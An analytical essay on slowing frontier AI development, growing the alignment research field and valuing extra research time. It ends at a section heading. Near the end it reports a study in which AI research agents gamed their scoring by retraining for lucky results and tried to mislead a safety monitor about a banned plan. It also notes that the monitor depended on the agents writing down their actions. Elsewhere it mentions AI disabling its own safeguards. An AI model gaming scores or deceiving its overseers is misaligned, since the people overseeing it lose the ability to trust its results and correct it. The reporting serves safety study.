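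Anthropic's main step was to delay pre-training of a new model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

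UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the pause, and Amodei expected these to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check that the company postponed anything. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the documents it filed on 26 October before selling shares. Tech Trenches accepts that this disclosure partly answers its objection, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal action. The delay was probably real, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic about its length and when the work is good enough to resume.

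The same newsletter notes that Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Delaying pre-training affects products that would have reached customers months later, so the company could do it without losing much revenue that quarter. The losses would come later, if a rival's next model was better. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

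### A waiting period between models

Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. He proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which he describes as an experiment.

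The effect depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it would make development s times as fast as the previous model did. During a wait of W days, the developers use the old model and finish W days of work. With the new one they could have done the same work in W ÷ s days, so the rule costs them the difference:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
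|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The table assumes that building the next model takes longer than the wait, and that nothing else, such as a chip shortage, delays the work.

A waiting period slows development only slightly while new models contribute little to it, and slows it more as the danger of runaway progress grows. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. If a new model could build its successor almost at once, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Anthropic's 14-day rule would therefore hardly slow a runaway process, but it would give staff two weeks to study each model before that model started work on the next.

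The rule would be hard to enforce because it depends heavily on what counts as safety work. A better method for making a model follow instructions can also make it a better programmer. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which of its work counts as safety work. An agency enforcing a law would need evaluators who understood the research well enough to make that decision.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training as well as release. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators. The last principle would limit the pace of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de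 frontera* reports that he would do this by blocking models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match, which he prefers to a cap on computing power. He suggests no specific levels and would leave an agency to set them.

These are close to the standing rules that Carlsmith recommends. But because the thresholds have no values yet, nobody can say how much delay the rules would cause. A high threshold might never stop a model, and a threshold that nobody knew how to meet would amount to an indefinite ban.

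### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their position is more demanding than Amodei's because it means that solving alignment would not be enough to justify going ahead.

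They also want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing, known as monitorability.

They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its progress.

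A regulator would have trouble using perplexity alone. The score depends on which text the model predicts and on how its developer divides that text into pieces. Pachocki has admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the score might not reflect a dangerous improvement.

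According to UA.News, OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its proposal has a more ambitious aim than Anthropic's but is much less developed as policy.

### What has become law

By December 2026, none of the proposals of 30 November had become law. Amodei's principles were an outline for Congress. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, and Casar responded to the outline by arguing that slowing down was not enough.

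Lotz reports that states have led American AI regulation so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. Laws like California's make companies disclose more without requiring them to slow development. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually uses, and worries that a company could meet any reporting requirement this way.

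The European Union postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How much time has this bought?

A six-week delay across the whole frontier would extend five remaining years by 2.3 percent. For a field of 600 alignment researchers, that would add about 69 researcher-years, equivalent to 14 more researchers working for all five years. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers (a returns exponent of 0.5), the delay would be equivalent to adding about 28 researchers.

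Anthropic's delay gains less time because it postpones dangerous AI only if Anthropic would otherwise have built it first, and then only until the next company catches up. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, with its closest rival four weeks behind, the delay gains an average of about nine days (a third of four weeks). That is equivalent to the work of about 3 researchers over five years, or 15 researcher-years.

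Even nine days may be an overestimate, because Anthropic could recover some of the time through its smaller experiments and the estimate ignores the chance that a less careful rival gets ahead. But the delay would be worth much more if it led other companies to wait. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top", and says that rivals often become interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. OpenAI matched his promise on evaluators, but no other company publicly matched the six-week delay in the days after he announced it.

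It is harder to gain research time by delaying a model's release. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most customers for four months, but a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Such a delay reduces the risk that outsiders misuse the model but may do little to postpone more dangerous systems.

The waiting period would gain more time if it became law. Suppose each frontier company builds two new generations a year and each new model makes development 1.2 times as fast. A 90-day wait would then add about 30 days to each year of progress, or 8 percent, which is equivalent to adding about 50 researchers to a field of 600. Anthropic's 14-day rule would be equivalent to adding about 8 researchers if every company followed it. Nobody has measured how much each new model speeds up development, so these figures only indicate the rough size of the difference a law could make.

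All these delays came while development was accelerating. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago. At that rate, if Anthropic lost six weeks of the coming year, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the earlier pace.

The staffing change at Anthropic may matter more than the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow, including some who led work on capabilities. If 100 of them did alignment research for a year, they would add 100 researcher-years, compared with 69 from a frontier-wide delay of six weeks. Many will work on security instead, and some may return to their old jobs in January. Still, a decision to slow down has enlarged the safety workforce, one of the side benefits Larsen and colleagues expected in 2022.

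Advocates mainly need to know how much effort it took to win the delay. On the nine-day estimate, a campaign that caused it with less than 15 person-years of work did better than the same people would have done as average researchers. Nobody can make that calculation properly, because Amodei says events rather than campaigners changed his mind, and many of the people who have argued for caution over the years work for him.

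### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the company was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger. That answers the charge of insincerity, but a company can believe in the danger and still shape rules for its own benefit.

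A later version of the criticism, made in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), is that outside evaluators would come from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. The field is small enough for this to be a reasonable worry about any system in which companies choose their own evaluators. Governments could reduce the problem by licensing evaluators and assigning them to companies, but that would give officials more power. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei has said nothing about how to keep those officials in check. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker.

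Some parts of Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic more than its smaller competitors. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, and a waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause, whereas a company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. His critics can point to a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state law.

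UA.News also reports a more general reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI rules openly and are suspicious of the companies. This may be true while a law is being passed, but it is less reassuring about the years afterwards, when agencies set thresholds and license testers with far fewer people watching.

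The charge that a slowdown would create a cartel applies to only some of these steps. Anthropic delayed its own model without an agreement, which any company may do. The charge is more relevant to shared standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI wants them so that careful companies are not at a "competitive disadvantage", and removing that disadvantage means restricting what competitors can do. A law written by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but not the worry about who influenced it.

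Critics also warn that China would gain from a delay. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by all the leading American companies would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead if Chinese companies continued at full speed, though they might not be able to, since they learn from American models. Amodei would tighten export controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centres, and thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

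These replies work for a delay of weeks, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. That is longer than the lead he describes, so the United States would expect to fall behind if it slowed down alone, unless export controls slowed China by about as much. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too, and by December 2026 the two governments had got no further than a hotline and a plan for more talks.

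## How easily can alignment research grow, and does growth bring progress?

AI companies have so far delayed their models by weeks or months, mostly for their own reasons. Meanwhile, technical AI safety has roughly doubled in size, from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's estimates. His totals including non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from 400 to 1,100.

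### How many people work on it?

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese listed every technical safety organisation he could find and used each one's staff page and published work to guess how many people there worked on safety full time. His estimates totalled 604 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations. The largest team, with 50 people, was at the British government's AI Security Institute.

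This method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many who work on safety elsewhere. It may miss a professor who studies how to make language models honest but never calls the work AI safety, and it includes few Chinese groups. Some of the figures for individual organisations are also too low. McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley at 10 people, but one of its researchers estimated about 18. Counting by hand can also make figures too high. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, pointed out that two institutes listed the same person.

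Another reader noticed that McAleese's 2025 figures for earlier years were higher than his original ones, as if he kept finding people he had missed. The reader calculated that if this pattern continued, the true number in 2025 would be 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's estimate, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. He now assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. This overstates the early field's size, so his growth rate for technical staff, 21 percent a year, is probably too low.

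Newer counts suggest that McAleese missed many safety staff inside the companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, or 3.4 percent. McAleese had 85 at the first three companies and did not list xAI. Replacing his figures with hers would raise his total to about 890, although the two may define safety work differently. The 3.4 percent also understates safety's share of research staff, because many of the 11,000 are not researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions and 28 percent of OpenAI's.

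The total also depends on what counts as relevant work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, according to *Safety Research & Resources*. But Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, warned that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. They later clarified that much of the field pursues this goal indirectly. A commenter on *PSA* thought that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if research on today's models is included.

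### Safety papers and the wider AI field

Published research has grown much faster than the number of people at safety organisations. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It identified 2,328 papers on AI safety from their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
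|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

Most of the new papers come from outside the organisations that McAleese counts. The researchers found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could check. This supports a commenter's suspicion, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety work in universities was growing faster than the new organisations. Some of the increase may reflect fashion, since an author can present the same experiment as safety research once reviewers become interested in the subject.

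Research on AI capabilities is growing quickly too. The number of papers on other subjects accepted by the same conferences grew by an average of 27 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. A reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If it grows by 35 percent a year while the technical safety workforce grows by 21 percent, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher will double in a little over six years.

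A large company can quickly change the size of the field. At 21 percent annual growth, a field of 604 people would add about 127 in a year. Anthropic plans to move more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work, which is nearly as many.

### What one more researcher costs

The usual way into the field is a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises a newcomer's project for a few months. The largest is MATS, formerly SERI MATS, which took two cohorts of 100 fellows in 2025. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of one additional fellow at $40,800, and reported that 80 percent of those who attended before 2025 now work on AI safety. At that rate, the cost is $51,000 for each person who ends up in the field. If half of those people would have entered it anyway, the cost for each person the program adds is about $102,000.

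Even that may be too low, because a fellowship can help someone get a job without increasing the number of jobs. MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job that another would have taken. MATS also warns that its alumni survey drew mostly engaged and successful people, so the results probably overstate the programme's benefits.

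The fellows who became founders are a clearer gain. About 10 percent of the earlier fellows started a safety organisation or team. One of these is Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". McAleese counts 19 researchers at Apollo, so one founder can add more to the field than many ordinary placements.

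Researchers still need funding after they are trained. MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month in computing (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). At Anthropic's rates, a full year would cost about $200,000 in pay and $180,000 in computing per fellow.

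If a working researcher costs roughly that much, five years of research cost $1.9 million, and finding and training the researcher adds only about 5 percent. Growing a field of 600 by 1 percent, or six people, would then cost about $12 million over five years. Senior staff at AI companies cost much more per person, and doctoral students cost much less.

Funders can easily afford grants of this size. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave MATS $3.4 million towards two of its programmes. But someone has to assess each proposal. One grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

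### Too few people to supervise newcomers

The field has plenty of applicants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. Someone who studied the field's hiring expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships across all programmes in 2026. Some people attend more than one fellowship, but the number is still far larger than the roughly 127 people a year that technical safety organisations add at McAleese's growth rate.

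Organisations lack experienced people to supervise newcomers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that this shortage holds back technical organisations even when they have money. A senior researcher can guide only a few junior ones before the quality of the work suffers. Employers therefore look for people who need little guidance, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. As a result, promising beginners may never get the experience they need to be hired.

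Supervision also takes time from some of the field's best researchers. Suppose a senior researcher produces five times as much as an average one, and spends a fifth of her time for a year training a newcomer. She gives up one researcher-year of output, the amount an average researcher produces in a year. If the newcomer produces half that amount during his training, the field has a net loss of half a researcher-year. If he then works independently at the average rate, he makes up the loss in six months. Over five years, the net gain is 3.5 researcher-years, compared with 5 if he had worked at the average rate from the start without supervision. If dangerous AI were only one year away, training him would reduce the total research done before it arrived.

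Newcomers who become supervisors allow the field to grow faster later. People who are not outstanding scientists can also relieve the shortage by managing research projects. But the employers MATS interviewed most wanted research taste (the ability to choose promising questions and drop unpromising ones), which usually takes years to develop. These employers also expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. If they are right, programmes that mainly teach people to run experiments will add less to the field than their past results suggest.

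### Access to models and computing power

Some safety work is possible only inside an AI company. For example, a change that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests may also make it refuse harmless ones or write worse code, so the engineer making the change has to test for all of these effects together on the company's own systems. MATS found that companies usually fill such jobs with their existing engineers. This makes it hard for outside programmes to expand that part of the field.

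Outside researchers can do a lot with published models and a computing budget. But if a company withholds its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, most of them have to wait to study it.

The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues against avoiding AI companies for fear of speeding up AI. It claims that researchers do worse work without computing power, technical know-how and the latest AI systems. One commenter doubted that the latest systems were so important. Their importance probably depends on the research question, because someone studying how deception first appears in a new model needs that model, but a mathematician working on a theory of goals may not need one at all.

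### Does a larger field make faster progress?

In *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*, Woods and Ace hope that recruiting thousands of people will bring in someone who is only a year away from a crucial insight. This is possible, and newcomers have produced useful results. Anthropic reports that more than 80 percent of the first group of its fellows produced papers. It also describes a project in which fellows showed that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could pick up that model's preference for owls, and that harmful traits could spread the same way.

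But other research fields have needed more and more people to keep progressing at the same speed. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that across the American economy, the progress each researcher produces has halved about every 13 years.

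We can't infer from this the returns exponent, λ, which determines how much output grows when the field does. Chip researchers may have duplicated one another's work. If each doubling stayed equally difficult and 18 times as many people were no faster at achieving it, λ would be 0. Alternatively, each doubling may have become 18 times as difficult, in which case λ could be 1, with every extra researcher contributing fully.

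The difference matters because rising difficulty also reduces the value of extra time. We can add it to the formula for research output:

progress = (N^λ × t)^γ

The new exponent, γ, is below 1 if problems get harder as the field advances. One percent more time raises progress by γ percent, and 1 percent more researchers raise it by λ × γ percent. If γ is 0.5, both strategies raise progress by half as much as they would if γ were 1, but 1 percent more researchers are still worth λ times as much as 1 percent more time. Bloom and colleagues' finding is a reason to expect less from either strategy, but it doesn't by itself favour buying time.

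Studies of patents are closer to what we need, because they compare companies' research spending with the patents those companies get at about the same time. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) puts most estimates of the exponent relating patents to research spending between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.1, a company that doubles its research spending gets 7 percent more patents, and at 0.6, it gets 52 percent more. But a patent is a poor measure of an idea's value, and most of these companies worked in established industries. In a field with only a few hundred people and many questions that nobody has tried to answer, researchers may duplicate less of one another's work.

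### When a few people do most of the work

Scientists vary greatly in how much they publish. In 1926, Alfred Lotka found that for every 100 scientists who published one paper, about 25 published two and only one published ten. The value of their research may vary even more, although Larsen and colleagues were guessing when they gave figures for alignment researchers.

Unequal productivity does not by itself make growth less useful. Suppose 5 people in a field of 100 each produce 20 units of research a year, and the other 95 produce 1 unit each, for a total of 195. If 100 more people join and 5 of them are also exceptional, output doubles to 390. If the field has already found all the exceptional researchers, the newcomers add only 100 units, and output rises by about half, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6.

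The second case is more likely if programmes are good at choosing the best applicants, because each additional place then goes to someone weaker. But hiring tests predict later performance only moderately well, and programmes have little time to read each of several thousand applications. Some applicants MATS rejected in 2026 may be better than some it accepted. Field-builders can also look for exceptional people in places that existing programmes rarely reach.

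### Steps that cannot run in parallel

Serial research limits how much a larger field can speed up progress, even when every recruit is excellent. Suppose the present field would need ten years to solve alignment, with four years of steps that must be done in order and six years of work that people can divide up. Twice as many researchers would need 4 + 6 ÷ 2 = 7 years, making progress 1.43 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. Doubling the field again would shorten the work only to five and a half years, and no number of researchers could finish it in less than four.

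If dangerous AI were three years away, recruitment alone could not solve alignment in time. A two-year delay would leave five years, which would be enough only if the field were also six times as large. Nobody knows how much alignment research must be done in sequence, because nobody has a complete plan for solving alignment.

A reasonable working range for λ is about 0.25 to 0.75. The patent estimates support the lower half, but λ may be higher because the field is young and could still find more exceptional people. Over the next year or two, the shortage of supervisors could push λ below this range. Nobody has measured λ for alignment, which would require an agreed unit of progress. The number of papers is a poor measure. The three conferences accepted about ten times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2023, but few researchers would claim that alignment advanced ten times as fast.

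### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some people fear that a larger alignment field would bring dangerous AI closer. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers concerned about safety did much to develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough that millions of people wanted to use it. ChatGPT's popularity brought more attention and money into AI.

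In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its new research private by default because it was worried about such effects. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that this kind of caution does too much harm, because alignment researchers learn less from one another and the people building advanced systems never see work that could make those systems safer. It adds that anyone who learns how to align a general intelligence will probably learn something about how to build one, so avoiding all spillovers would rule out much of the best research. It also quotes someone involved in MIRI's policy who later thought they had been "overly cautious".

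A commenter on the essay preferred to decide case by case whether to publish. Suppose a researcher has an idea that others will certainly discover on the way to building general AI. She can keep it private until someone else announces it, then publish the safety work that depends on it. This avoids speeding up AI, but nobody else can build on her safety work in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if the idea would help developers a lot and safety researchers only a little.

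Expanding alignment research can help even if the research speeds up dangerous AI, as long as the speedup is small. In a field of 600 researchers, with five years left before dangerous AI and a λ of 0.5, hiring one more helps unless her work brings dangerous AI forward by more than about a day and a half. Most papers surely have a much smaller effect than that, but a method as useful as reinforcement learning from human feedback could have a much larger one.

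People can also take what they learn into capabilities work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) found three former fellows who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two were helping with the main training of Anthropic's models, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was at a programme for new safety companies. Fellows who take such jobs seem to be rare, but founders may matter more than employees. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* claims that the alignment community and its ideas played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

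If so, a single company could undo years of recruitment. On the same assumptions, adding a tenth to a field of 600 people is worth about three months of delay. A one-in-four chance that one of the recruits starts a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a year would cancel that gain. The usual reply is that someone else would have built these companies anyway, and with less concern for safety. Nobody can test this, but the risk is a good reason for field-builders to care about where their recruits go next.

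### Do companies already fund the useful part?

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models obey instructions, refuse criminal requests and resist manipulation. A donor who pays for this work may only save a company money. The field could then grow mostly through research that would have happened anyway, while few people work on aligning systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

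Some evidence supports this. The commenter on *PSA* who counted a few hundred alignment researchers also said that people had invested much more in gradual improvements than in methods that would keep working however capable AI became. Published research is similarly uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 457 were about training models to behave as intended and 286 were about attacking models to find their faults. Only 34 were about models that scheme or deceive, and 9 were about control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. The actual gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers who study less commercial subjects often publish in reports and on forums instead.

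Commercial work can also help with the harder problem. The same commenter expected several techniques that researchers are developing on today's models to remain important for stronger ones, including ways to supervise work that people cannot easily check. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the conference survey, with 657 papers. It could one day reveal a deceptive goal that does not show in a model's answers. Nguyen and peterbarnett add that many people are trying to align the next models so that those models can help align later ones.

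So the objection applies more to growth in general than to growth that funders direct. Suppose that 100 people in a field of 600 work on problems that companies neglect, and that λ is 0.5. If 60 recruits spread evenly across the field, 10 join this group, which grows by 10 percent and produces 5 percent more. If all 60 join it, it grows by 60 percent and produces 26 percent more. But a group of 100 people has few senior researchers, and they would have to train most of the newcomers.

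## When is extra time worth most, and does automated research change the answer?

Human researchers take years to train, but AI systems have begun to do some alignment research. If AI systems take over much of this work, an extra month just before dangerous AI arrives could allow far more research than an extra month today. That would strengthen the case for buying time, if the delay comes late enough.

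### Early time and end time

Larsen and colleagues called this late period "end time." Their example of a way to gain more of it is a test that reveals misbehavior in a nearly finished model, so that its developer slows down and warns the other laboratories.

A pause today can use up end time. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a less careful rival. If it pauses for four months now, it will have only two months of lead left when its models become dangerous.

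Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, made a broader version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. At about the same point, AI may become able to hack the servers it runs on and disable its own safeguards. Having six months instead of two for certain alignment tasks could then make an enormous difference. Measuring research effort as researchers multiplied by years hides this, because four extra months add only 7 percent to five years. If some tasks are possible only in that final period, the same four months triple the time available for them.

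Shulman also expects governments to be much more willing to act once they can see what AI can do. He worries that a voluntary pause before then would waste some of the opportunity. The companies most concerned about extinction would stop, so the least concerned would gain influence. The same would happen between countries, especially if a pause covered training but let others keep building chip factories and data centres, as the 2023 open letter would have done.

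He thinks the best outcome might be an international deal that regulates the pace of progress when AI is close to fully automating AI research. The next best might be a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. A close race between companies might be the worst. He would view an early pause more favorably if it were binding and all the great powers agreed to it.

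Events in 2026 support part of this. Anthropic could not use the lead it had lost over Mythos a second time, but it delayed its next model later that year, and OpenAI paused twice. New incidents and faster progress gave both companies fresh reasons to stop.

### Preparing for a late pause

Waiting for the best moment is risky because people may not recognise it in time. If the dangerous period lasts only a few months, governments won't have time to negotiate a treaty, find the world's chips and train inspectors. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. Even the biologists who faced no industry opposition needed about a year to agree on a halt.

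Carlsmith therefore wants governments to start "building the brakes" now, so that they can slow AI down if they get stronger evidence of danger. Shulman doesn't disagree, and he supported an American order that required companies to report on the training of powerful new models, because it let officials see what was happening without slowing progress much. The two positions are compatible if governments prepare early but don't stop AI development until later.

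The philosopher Toby Ord also expects an agreement to become easier near the threshold. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks people will be able to see the danger in what existing systems do, instead of having to extrapolate. But he expects this only if progress is gradual. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first laboratory to automate its research could gain a lead worth many years, which would give everyone a stronger reason to race.

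A campaigner can compare a delay now with a delay near the end by multiplying the value of each by the chance of getting it. If a month at the end is worth five months now, she should save her effort for the end only if her chance of winning a month then is more than a fifth of her chance now. Someone who expects governments to lose control of events near the end may reasonably act earlier.

It is also unclear whether it is still early. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year before, largely thanks to AI, so the period Shulman described may have started. His 2023 arguments against a pause are weaker when applied to late 2026.

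### What automated researchers can do

The best evidence on automated alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study published in August through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, publicly available models.

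| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example as role-play |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or secretly to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows is false |
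| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each described its proposed training method in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents read one another's findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

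The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 40 percent to 70 percent on a test closes half the gap. The program combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. This stopped agents from getting a high overall score by doing well on one test and neglecting the others.

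Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. They also reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

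Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after testing. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 percent on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at only 20 percent.

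The difference in cost is more impressive. Each agent used about $4 of AI computing an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours each cost about $960, compared with up to $1,200 for one human's eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the chips used for training or the time people spent designing the tests.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This experiment is closer to the task that matters, in which today's AI helps align its successor. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, so 65 percent may overstate how safe the model would be in use.

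As a side effect, the main experiment also made the small models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The models still passed the researchers' check for lost capabilities because it could reliably detect only larger drops.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, they tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. But the monitor caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which a future model might not do.

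The biggest limit is the choice of task. All ten failures have tests that a computer can score, but nobody has such a test for whether a superhuman system is hiding its goals. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for several days would also take far longer to study than ones that show up in 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

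### If AI does ten times as much as people

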